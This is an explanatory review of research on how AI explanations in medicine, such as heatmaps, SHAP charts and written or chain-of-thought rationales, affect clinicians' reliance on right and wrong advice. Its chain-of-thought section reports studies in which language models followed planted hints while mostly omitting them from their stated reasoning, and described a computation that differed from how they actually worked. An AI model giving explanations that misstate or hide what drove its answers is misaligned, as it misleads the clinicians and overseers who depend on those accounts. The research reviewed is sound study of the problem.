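The lack of a clear benefit is surprising because the explanations revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted information unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A similar clue made most students in the wolf and husky experiment distrust their classifier, but those students were judging the model as a whole. The clinicians had to diagnose individual patients,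 and they saw only three with the biased model.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude from their review of medical imaging that it remains unclear how attribution explanations, such as heatmaps, relate to automation bias.

### Written explanations can make overreliance worse

The best evidence that an explanation can add to the harm comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI's suggestion was right about 70% of the time.

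Participants read 20 films with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each format came from a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next. In fact, the same image classifier produced all the suggestions, and a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations.

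Three expert radiologists had judged beforehand whether each suggestion was right and had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. An explanation can score well even when it supports a wrong diagnosis. For example, a paragraph might accurately describe a cloudy area at the base of the right lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia when the real cause is a partly collapsed lung.

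Across all films, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were less accurate with only the written explanation than with a heatmap (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3). About six suggestions in each set of 20 were wrong, so the 85 participants read roughly 510 films with wrong advice in each condition, and 7.3 points amounts to about 37 more mistakes.

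These figures compare written explanations with other explanations. Showing that written explanations make overreliance worse requires comparing them with the suggestion alone, and the result of that comparison is narrower. Kayser and colleagues report that participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a relatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none. They report no such increase for wrong suggestions in general.

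Another reason for caution is that the researchers tested many combinations of explanation type, explanation quality and correct or incorrect advice, and some effects lost statistical significance when they corrected for the number of tests. But they had registered their plans in advance and chosen the number of participants based on pilot studies, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. The result isn't settled, but the study is a better test than most in this field.

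Participants also did 4.9 points worse with a heatmap than with the suggestion alone on films that paired a wrong suggestion with a good heatmap or a right suggestion with a poor one. Because that figure combines both kinds of film, only part of the loss is overreliance. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong suggestion rated the heatmap as more useful the less accurate it was, presumably because a highlight in an irrelevant place alerted them to the mistake. They did not rate written explanations this way.

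The language component dates from before 2024 and was far less fluent than the models of late 2026. Better writing might make wrong answers more persuasive, although a more capable model would also give fewer of them. Some newer evidence comes from Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In it, Xu says, apparently about the skin-disease research described earlier, that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. But deference includes accepting right advice, so these results don't measure overreliance alone.

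In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues compared local and global explanations. Local explanations, such as heatmaps, are about the particular film, while global explanations describe how the model reaches its decisions in general. When the AI was right, physicians were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones. Both versions of the AI gave explanations, so the comparison can't show whether either type makes wrong advice more persuasive than no explanation would.

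### What an 86% agreement rate means

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed the records of patients with COVID-19, along with predictions of whether each patient needed to be in hospital or could go home. Each clinician saw ten patients, including five the researchers had chosen because the prediction was wrong. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, which looks much more alarming than any of the earlier figures.

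In total, the clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 assessments. The prediction was wrong in 50 of the 100, so even if the clinicians agreed with every right prediction, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

Some of those 36 may not have been mistakes. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and another competent doctor might have decided differently. Comments from two clinicians who reasoned aloud suggested that the wrongly predicted cases were much harder to classify than the others, and agreeing with the AI about a borderline patient is less worrying than accepting an obvious error.

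The order of the cases may also have raised the figure. The researchers showed every clinician the five correct predictions first, so that early errors would not turn them against the explanations. By the sixth patient, the clinicians had good reason to think the AI was reliable.

The study's main limitation is that it had no condition without explanations. For every patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a diagram of a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on one another) before saying whether they agreed with the prediction. They did not record their own decision first. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that explanations may be encouraging overreliance, but the clinicians might have agreed just as often with the predictions alone. The figure also comes from only ten people at one hospital, so it is a poor guide to what other clinicians would do.

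### Why a wrong answer might become more convincing

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's pull on their pathology experts by treating each assisted estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own earlier estimate + w × AI's estimate

If w is 0, the expert ignores the AI, and if w is 1, the expert adopts the AI's estimate. When the researchers fitted a version of this equation to the data, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.55. Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate 20%, and the AI estimates 40%. With w at 0.44, the pathologist's final estimate is about 29%. That is above the 25% threshold, so the laboratory may run a DNA test on a sample with too few tumour cells and get a false negative.

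Moving towards advice is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving advice a weight of about one half can be rational. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, but they did so less strongly and could not be certain which estimate was worse. The rise in the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure is more suggestive of bias, since one would expect it if people rely on a ready-made figure when they have little time to think.

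Anchoring can explain why clinicians follow wrong advice that has no explanation, but it can't by itself account for the different effects of written explanations and heatmaps in the chest X-ray experiment, because the AI's suggestions came from the same classifier in every condition. Some numbers shown on a screen also seem to influence clinicians more than others. In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, the AI's recommended doses significantly shifted doctors' prescriptions, but doses chosen by other doctors did not.

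People may also take an explanation as a sign of competence, and so trust a tool more whatever reasons it gives. Participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues liked the written explanations best, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They agreed with the AI on 67.3% of films when they had only the written explanation, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

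If text makes a tool seem more competent, people should accept more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. There is some sign of this: when a right suggestion had a relatively poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap. Accepting more of both would also explain why the differences cancelled out over all the films. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that a US military research programme that shaped the field from 2016 made users' trust its central objective. Explanations that build trust would be expected to make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

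However, the participants gave their opinions of the four versions after reading all the films, so they may have thought highly of the text version because they had so often agreed with it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who said they considered the AI more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels.

In the remaining mechanism, the explanation prompts the clinician to look for confirming evidence. A chest film contains many faint shadows, and a radiologist who has just read "cloudy area at the right base, consistent with pneumonia" may look there, find a shadow and stop looking. On this account, an explanation is most dangerous when it attaches an accurate description to a wrong diagnosis, because the reader can check the description and find that it is true. Kayser and colleagues found that text explanations increased agreement with wrong suggestions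 in this situation. If the text worked by creating a general impression of competence instead, its effect would not obviously depend on whether the details were accurate.

The experiments with the imaginary drug show how confirming evidence can accumulate even without an explanation. Physicians gave the useless drug to more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive". At the rates they gave it, they would see about 16 of these patients take it and recover, but only eight of the others. This difference came from their own treatment choices, but someone who counted those recoveries and overlooked the patients who recovered without the drug would conclude that the labels were right.

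But a radiologist who finds the shadow that the text describes has learned something true about the film, and may reasonably take the diagnosis more seriously. To tell a biased search from a reasonable inference, researchers would need to know what else the reader looked at and which alternatives they considered. They could also show some readers a fluent paragraph with no clinical content. This should increase agreement with wrong answers if explanations persuade mainly as a sign of competence, but have little effect if readers need a specific feature to find on the film.

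## Can an explanation mislead when the AI's answer is right?

Suppose the patient does have pneumonia in the right lung, and the chest X-ray tool outputs "pneumonia", but the heatmap is warmest over the left shoulder. A radiologist who takes the heatmap seriously may reject the correct diagnosis. Even if the radiologist accepts it, they may still form a false idea of what the tool responds to.

Advice and explanations can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In the table, an explanation counts as right if it points to something that is on the film and is a sign of the diagnosis the tool gave.

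| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice:** the patient has pneumonia and the tool outputs "pneumonia" | The heatmap covers the cloudy area that the pneumonia has caused. | The heatmap covers the left shoulder. |
| **Wrong advice:** the patient has heart failure and the tool outputs "pneumonia" | The heatmap covers a real cloudy area, but the cause is fluid from the failing heart. | The heatmap covers the left shoulder. |

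A heatmap over the shoulder may help the radiologist to catch wrong advice, but it encourages underreliance when the advice is right.

Advice and its explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. An experiment that varies only the advice, and gives every answer an explanation that fits it, covers only the two combinations with right explanations. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) sorted earlier research by combination. They listed ten papers for each combination with a right explanation, but only two for right advice with a wrong explanation and three for wrong advice with a wrong explanation.

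Studies that use a real tool's explanations without grading them probably include all four combinations but average them together, so harm in one can cancel out a benefit in another. The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues is an exception because it graded the explanations separately from the advice.

### How an explanation becomes misleading

The method that produces the explanation may describe the model incorrectly. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested this for Grad-CAM-type heatmaps by dividing each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covering one cell at a time with the image's average shade, and recording how much the classifier's score changed. If a heatmap is faithful, covering its warmest cells should change the score most. The rank correlation between the cells' warmth and their effect on the score was 0.20 for one common image network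 and 0.14 for another, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

Covering cells is an imperfect check, because a blank square makes the film unlike anything in the training data, and a large cloudy area can still be visible with one cell covered. But an earlier paper reported similar correlations (0.21 and 0.17) on a different set of films, so the poor match is not limited to one data set. In the newer paper, one method's heatmaps were more plausible, in that they matched boxes drawn by radiologists better, at least by a loose standard of overlap. But they were less faithful, because they matched the classifier less well in every comparison.

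Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanations made by approximating a model can never be completely faithful. If a simple model matched the original in every respect, people could just read the simple model, and the original wouldn't need explaining. This shows that such explanations are always incomplete, but they can still be correct about what they include.

A heatmap in the wrong place may still be faithful to the network. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the warmest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of 520 findings with one network and 38.1% with another. When radiologists marked the most representative point themselves, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. A heatmap's miss could mean that it misrepresented the network, or that the network was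 responding to something outside the outline.

Networks often respond to things that accompany a disease rather than to the disease itself. Suppose our tool learned from X-rays at a hospital where the sickest patients were imaged in bed, with a portable machine that stamps a marker on the film. The tool now outputs "pneumonia" for a patient who has it, and a faithful heatmap highlights the marker. The radiologist correctly learns that the tool relied on the marker. That is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, but it isn't evidence that the patient doesn't have it. The sensible response is to ignore the tool and read the film unaided.

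The more often right answers come with misplaced heatmaps, the less a misplaced heatmap should count against an answer. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 films, and its heatmap is misplaced on 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A radiologist who rejected every answer with a misplaced heatmap would reject 24 right answers to catch 12 wrong ones.

A heatmap can mislead even when it marks the right place, because it doesn't show what the network responded to there. If the network responded to a skin fold that happens to lie over the pneumonia, the radiologist may wrongly conclude that the tool can recognise pneumonia.

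Finally, readers may mistake a correlation for a cause. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations in this field generally describe how a model works rather than what causes what in the world. For example, a list of scores might correctly show that "antibiotics already started" raised the predicted risk of pneumonia by 15 points. Antibiotics don't cause pneumonia, but doctors prescribe them when they already suspect an infection, so a prescription helps the model predict pneumonia. The prediction may be right and the list may accurately describe the model, but a reader who took it as a list of causes might stop a drug the patient needs.

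### Two experiments with right answers and wrong explanations

Spitzer and colleagues ran a non-clinical experiment in which 160 people, in four groups of 40, classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six photographs alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. Afterwards they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. The AI's answers were always right, but in one group each answer came with a short explanation that did not fit the style the AI had named.

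| Group | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the AI was always right, anyone who made a mistake with its help had rejected correct advice. People who saw wrong explanations made mistakes on 14.0% of photographs, compared with 7.5% for people who saw correct explanations, a statistically significant difference. People who saw only the AI's answers made mistakes on 12.1%, which was not significantly different from 14.0%. The main task therefore showed that people make fewer mistakes with correct explanations than with wrong ones, but it did not show that wrong explanations are worse than none.

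The results were roughly the same when people later classified photographs alone. The group that had seen wrong explanations did 9.2 points worse than the group that had seen right ones, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The wrong-explanation group did only 2.1 points worse than the answer-only group, and 12 points better than people who had never had help.

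The evidence that wrong explanations cause lasting harm comes from the written descriptions. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen only the answers, and the difference remained significant after correction. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, after psychological research in which misleading information distorted people's memories of an event. The result is fragile because the researchers tested only for harm, and a test for a difference in either direction would not have reached the usual significance threshold.

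If the effect occurs in medicine, it could be hard to notice. A trainee might report pneumonia correctly for months with the tool's help while learning the wrong signs of it, and a supervisor who checked only the diagnoses would see no problem.

*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) also studied right answers with misleading explanations, in a non-clinical experiment with only 22 students. Each student received 19 logic puzzles, along with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot was right on 13, with sound explanations for seven and misleading ones for six. In one puzzle, the odd word out was "flowers", because the other words were names of particular flowers. The chatbot chose "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were colours.

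The students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation. A score picked at random from the condition with sound explanations would be higher than one from the condition with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The two conditions used different puzzles, but the researchers report that the ones with misleading explanations were easier. Because every puzzle came with an explanation, the experiment can't show whether a misleading explanation is worse than none.

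Cabitza and colleagues call this the XAI (explainable AI) halo effect. They define it as a bad explanation making people wary of good advice, so that they reject it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a different effect, in which students were so satisfied with the explanations that they didn't check the answers. But students who accepted the answers would have been right, so this can't explain the lower accuracy. Wariness fits the errors better, though one might expect wary students to be less confident, and their confidence did not fall significantly. Some students may instead have followed the misleading reasoning to a different option.

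### Why a fluent rationale may not describe the computation

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model generates before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this text may not match the computation behind the answer. One is that a model processes many things in parallel, whereas text presents one step at a time. For example, researchers traced how an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. It combined direct calculation with stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

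A chain of thought can still be part of the computation, since a model may need to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem. Barez and colleagues accept this and say researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. They also found that, of 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, 14 based central claims on the assumption that the text was a true account of the model's reasoning.

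One way to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning is to delete the evidence it cites and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 this way on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Deleting the words that a reasoning step had quoted from the question changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six mostly small models. Deleting a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and attach reasons afterwards.

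These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a cloudy X-ray would make the same diagnosis without the cough, but the cough was still one of the reasons. The AI may keep a right answer after a deletion because the question contains plenty of other evidence for it, and may easily change a wrong answer because the evidence for it was weak. Bolla and colleagues' results fit this interpretation, since answers changed more often on harder questions.

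In a more informative test, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the option it named 74% to 85% of the time. Two of the three models almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third, Claude 4.1 Opus, mentioned it about half the time. When the hint was right, the models scored 99% or 100%, compared with 86% to 92% without a hint.

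Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In their non-clinical tests, many of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. When they gave the models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

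An explanation can mislead a clinician even when the AI's answer is right, if it leaves out the information that decided the answer. Suppose a referring doctor writes "possible pneumonia" on an X-ray request. The AI tool bases its answer on that note, but its explanation mentions only a cloudy area in the right lung. The patient does have pneumonia, so the answer is right, but the radiologist mistakenly treats it as a second opinion independent of the referring doctor's.

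*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a test for models that read medical images. Researchers change a detail in the model's own reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and check whether the answer changes to match. Even a matching change would be ambiguous, because these models tend to follow whatever text they receive.

### How readers respond to written reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a non-clinical experiment in which 125 people were given hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with AI answers that were right half the time. People who saw no explanation accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Those who saw the model's full chain of thought accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. A third group saw an argument for the answer that a model had written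 afterwards, and accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But in their figures, the chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers only. The arguments written afterwards raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, or about four judgements in 100, which could easily be chance.

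The arguments came from a different model, which had not solved the problems. Yet participants rated them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the AI's own chain of thought.

Readers are also poor at noticing what a rationale leaves out. In another non-clinical experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people AI judgements about moral scenarios, many with errors planted in the reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of self-contradictory texts and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those missing an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the texts that had none, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors. These participants could compare the text with the picture it described, but a radiologist cannot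 see that a hint influenced a model's answer.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suggest why people defer to the reasons an AI gives. The text resembles a person thinking aloud, so readers come to see the tool as capable of judgement. To defer, they must also believe that the tool knows more than they do, since few people would let just anyone calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues offer this as an argument, not an experimental finding, and conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

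### Does faithfulness matter if the reader can check the evidence?

That recommendation may go too far, because an unfaithful explanation can still contain useful evidence. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can use it to understand and verify that diagnosis.

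The case for checkable evidence is convincing when the doctor can see the evidence, such as a cloudy area on a film. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained to set out the steps a radiologist would follow. In the developers' own study, the full reasoning helped expert radiologists look for errors, made them more confident and helped them finish reports sooner. The help with errors supports the case for checkable evidence, but the gains in confidence and speed are harder to interpret, since radiologists who checked less would also finish sooner.

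The benefit depends on readers checking the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who made more use of the underlying evidence were less willing to rely on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations were more willing. The relationships were weak, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been quicker to consult the evidence. Still, it is unwise to assume that someone who has read an explanation has checked the evidence for it.

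Checking what an explanation mentions also won't reveal what it omits. An explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis might correctly list a fever, a cough and a cloudy area but leave out the enlarged heart that points to heart failure.

Checking the evidence for one patient also doesn't show how the tool will perform on the next. Barez and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can hide systematic errors. If the tool's right answers depend on the portable machine's marker, a rationale about cloudy lungs will hide the fault, perhaps until the hospital replaces the machine and the tool starts giving wrong answers.

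## Do clinicians read explanations correctly?

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who takes it to mean more than it does. To judge the tool's diagnosis from its heatmap, the radiologist has to work out what the network responded to in the highlighted area, whether that is a sign of pneumonia, and whether the rest of the X-ray suggests a different diagnosis.

Heatmap colours are easy to misread. Software usually scales each heatmap to its own highest value, so the warmest spot can look just as red when the pneumonia score is 55% as when it is 99%. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so a blue area may have lowered the score or had no effect on it. A radiologist who assumes that blue areas are irrelevant could overlook evidence against pneumonia.

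### Misreadings of a correct SHAP chart

A SHAP chart looks easier to interpret because it has numbers instead of colours. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. The average risk is 10%, the patient's risk is 15%, and the chart divides the difference into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. A doctor could easily conclude that bringing the blood pressure down to normal would cut the patient's risk by four points. But the model may have learned an association that isn't causal. Even the model's own risk estimate might not fall by four points if a normal blood pressure were entered.

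The earlier SHAP example shows why. The average predicted risk of pneumonia was 20%, and a patient with both a fever and low oxygen had a predicted risk of 70%. The chart gave the fever 20 points and low oxygen 30. Suppose that a quarter of all patients have a fever, a third have low oxygen, and neither makes the other more likely. These predictions would produce exactly that chart:

| | Normal oxygen | Low oxygen |
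|---|---|---|
| **No fever** | 10% | 30% |
| **Fever** | 10% | 70% |

The chart is correct, but a doctor could draw several false conclusions from it, such as taking the fever's score of 20 as the number of points the prediction would fall if the fever went away. The prediction would fall by 40 points, from 70% to 30%. If the patient's oxygen returned to normal instead, it would fall by 60 points, though the chart shows 30. The scores are smaller than these changes because SHAP compares the patient with an average patient, who may or may not have a fever, and because it splits the effect of their combination between the two features.

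The doctor might also think that a fever always adds 20 points. For a patient with a fever and normal oxygen, the chart would give the fever +5 and the normal oxygen −15, for a prediction of 10%. Even the +5 is misleading, because the prediction for a patient with normal oxygen is 10% with or without a fever. The fever scores above zero only because SHAP also counts the order in which the fever comes first, before the oxygen level is known.

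A score of zero can also mislead. Suppose the software compares each patient with a reference group in which everyone has a fever. The average prediction for that group is 30%, so the original patient's chart would start at 30%, with zero points for fever and 40 for low oxygen. The model, patient and prediction haven't changed, but a doctor might now conclude that the model doesn't use fever. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient in the data may not represent typical clinical cases.

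The units can also confuse readers. In a worked example with real heart disease data, Padmanabhan and colleagues report that one patient's scores add up to −0.1915, and describe this as a predicted risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are correct. The average risk is about 53% and this patient's is about 34%, which is 19 percentage points lower, or 36% lower in relative terms. Some charts use log-odds instead of probabilities. On that scale, a bar of +1 raises a risk from 50% to 73%, but from 5% to only about 13%.

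Doctors may also expect similar patients to have similar charts. But SHAP scores for a complex model can be unstable, and the chart doesn't show this, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They describe a related problem with counterfactual explanations in a non-clinical example. A bank refuses a loan to an applicant with $4,000 in her account and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She may assume that a larger balance would also qualify, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money, but the explanation guarantees neither. Günther and colleagues want whoever provides an explanation to state in plain words which conclusions it supports, so that readers don't need to know this already.

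### Felt and tested understanding

Misreadings would do less harm if clinicians knew when they had not understood. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians (ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists) about AI analyses of retinal scans, which doctors can use to detect eye damage from cancer drugs. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians' comprehension varied significantly across six types of AI output, and they often overestimated how much they had understood.

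Ud Din and colleagues do not give the size of this gap, and Wysocki and colleagues' main results concern trust. The study is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of how much it matters. The clinicians generally agreed that they did not know enough about working with AI and wanted more training. Apparently people can admit this and still overestimate how well they have understood a particular output.

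*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) found a similar mismatch in two studies of explanations in healthcare. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and records how the output changes. In both studies, participants felt they understood the text version of Occlusion-1 better than SHAP. But there was no evidence that they were better at recognising the correct definition of the explanation they had seen when it was Occlusion-1, though the results don't rule out a moderate benefit. This test combined the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1, so text alone might have helped.

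Radiologists don't always rate explanations highly. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues in which ten radiologists assessed attribution maps from a model that detects lesions on prostate MRI scans. The radiologists found the maps hard to interpret, did not trust them and saw no clinical use for them. Their main complaint was that the maps marked the wrong places. In a companion study from 2022, also with ten radiologists, attribution maps did not improve lesion detection.

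The radiologists may have given these low ratings because they read the maps correctly and saw that what had influenced the network made no medical sense. A radiologist who noticed this would have understood more than one who found the same map clear. In a 2023 study by Hamm and colleagues, seven radiologists who tried interactive concept-based explanations for prostate MRI reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately. The studies differed in design as well as in the type of explanation, and seven people are too few to show whether the type of explanation made the difference.

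### When more detail makes an explanation harder to use

Understanding an explanation takes effort that the clinician could spend on the patient. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 studies and found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence but often increased their cognitive load, the mental effort of taking in and retaining information. A radiologist who gets a heatmap, a confidence score and a list of findings has to interpret and compare all three and still read the film.

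In their breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) varied how much detail an AI tool's explanations gave. As Ud Din and colleagues describe it, the simplest version gave no detailed explanation. Other versions added confidence scores, then a map of the tumour's location, and then an enhanced map with confidence levels. With more detail, the clinicians found the tool harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses, but their trust in it did not change significantly.

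Cognitive load is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy, but there may be others. Each version added a particular kind of information, so the content may have mattered as well as the amount. For example, a map that marks the wrong place could mislead even a reader with plenty of time and attention. Overreliance may also have contributed, because Ud Din and colleagues list this experiment among those in which explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

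If dense explanations are the problem, shorter ones in clinical language might help, and clinicians seem to prefer them. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated explanations of a model that analyses clinical text. They rated charts of symptoms with a short written summary highest, above the usual SHAP charts and heatmaps of individual words. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, experts outside medicine found the SHAP plot confusing, and one said they usually understood written text better than plots.

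People may prefer an explanation format that doesn't improve their decisions. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this in non-clinical experiments on hiring. Students and human resources employees each judged whether 16 job applicants met a list of criteria, with AI advice that was right for 75% of the applicants. In two experiments, the advice was explained with a heatmap over the words of each résumé. A third used a simpler bar chart showing how fully the applicant met each criterion. An applicant was suitable only if every bar reached 100%.

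| Explanation | Correct with advice alone | Correct with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, first experiment | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, second experiment | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar chart | 72.6% | 74.3% |

The bar chart was associated with a slightly larger gain than the heatmaps, but Cecil and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation had much effect. The chart was so simple that misreading it is unlikely to fully explain the small effect. To check whether a bar was right, participants still had to search the résumé for evidence, and in at least some of the experiments they had limited time for each résumé.

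### How closely people look at explanations

Clinicians may also pay little attention to an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) followed up their sepsis experiment by putting 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw an AI's recommended doses on a screen with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed their choice. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

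The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, and say the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors.

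This result is weaker than it may sound, because 94 is a quarter more than 75, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect a real difference. So the experiment leaves open whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar and possibly overlapping simulation. It also reports that unsafe advice drew more attention but that attention to the explanations did not differ.

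The doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the patient, the chart or the monitor (23.7 versus 12.0 times a minute). People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been reading the AI's output less carefully. But neither blinks nor fixations show what someone has understood, and a long look can be a sign of confusion.

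A larger, non-clinical experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), found more direct signs of skimming. It analysed data from 283 people who predicted online whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this step. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction.

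That test exaggerates the problem, because the researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. If people skip explanations when the AI agrees with them, an explanation is unlikely to alert them to a mistake they share with the AI. For example, a radiologist who has mistaken heart failure for pneumonia has little reason to study the heatmap if the tool has made the same mistake.

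The format of the explanation made a large difference, though all three formats showed the same kind of information. When the AI disagreed with participants, a text explanation multiplied their odds of switching to its answer by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and a bar chart multiplied them by 4.9. Highlighting had no clear effect. The estimates are very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for text is 2.0 to 21.7), and highlighting may have been easier to overlook. Still, people who carefully weighed the content would probably have responded to the three formats more similarly.

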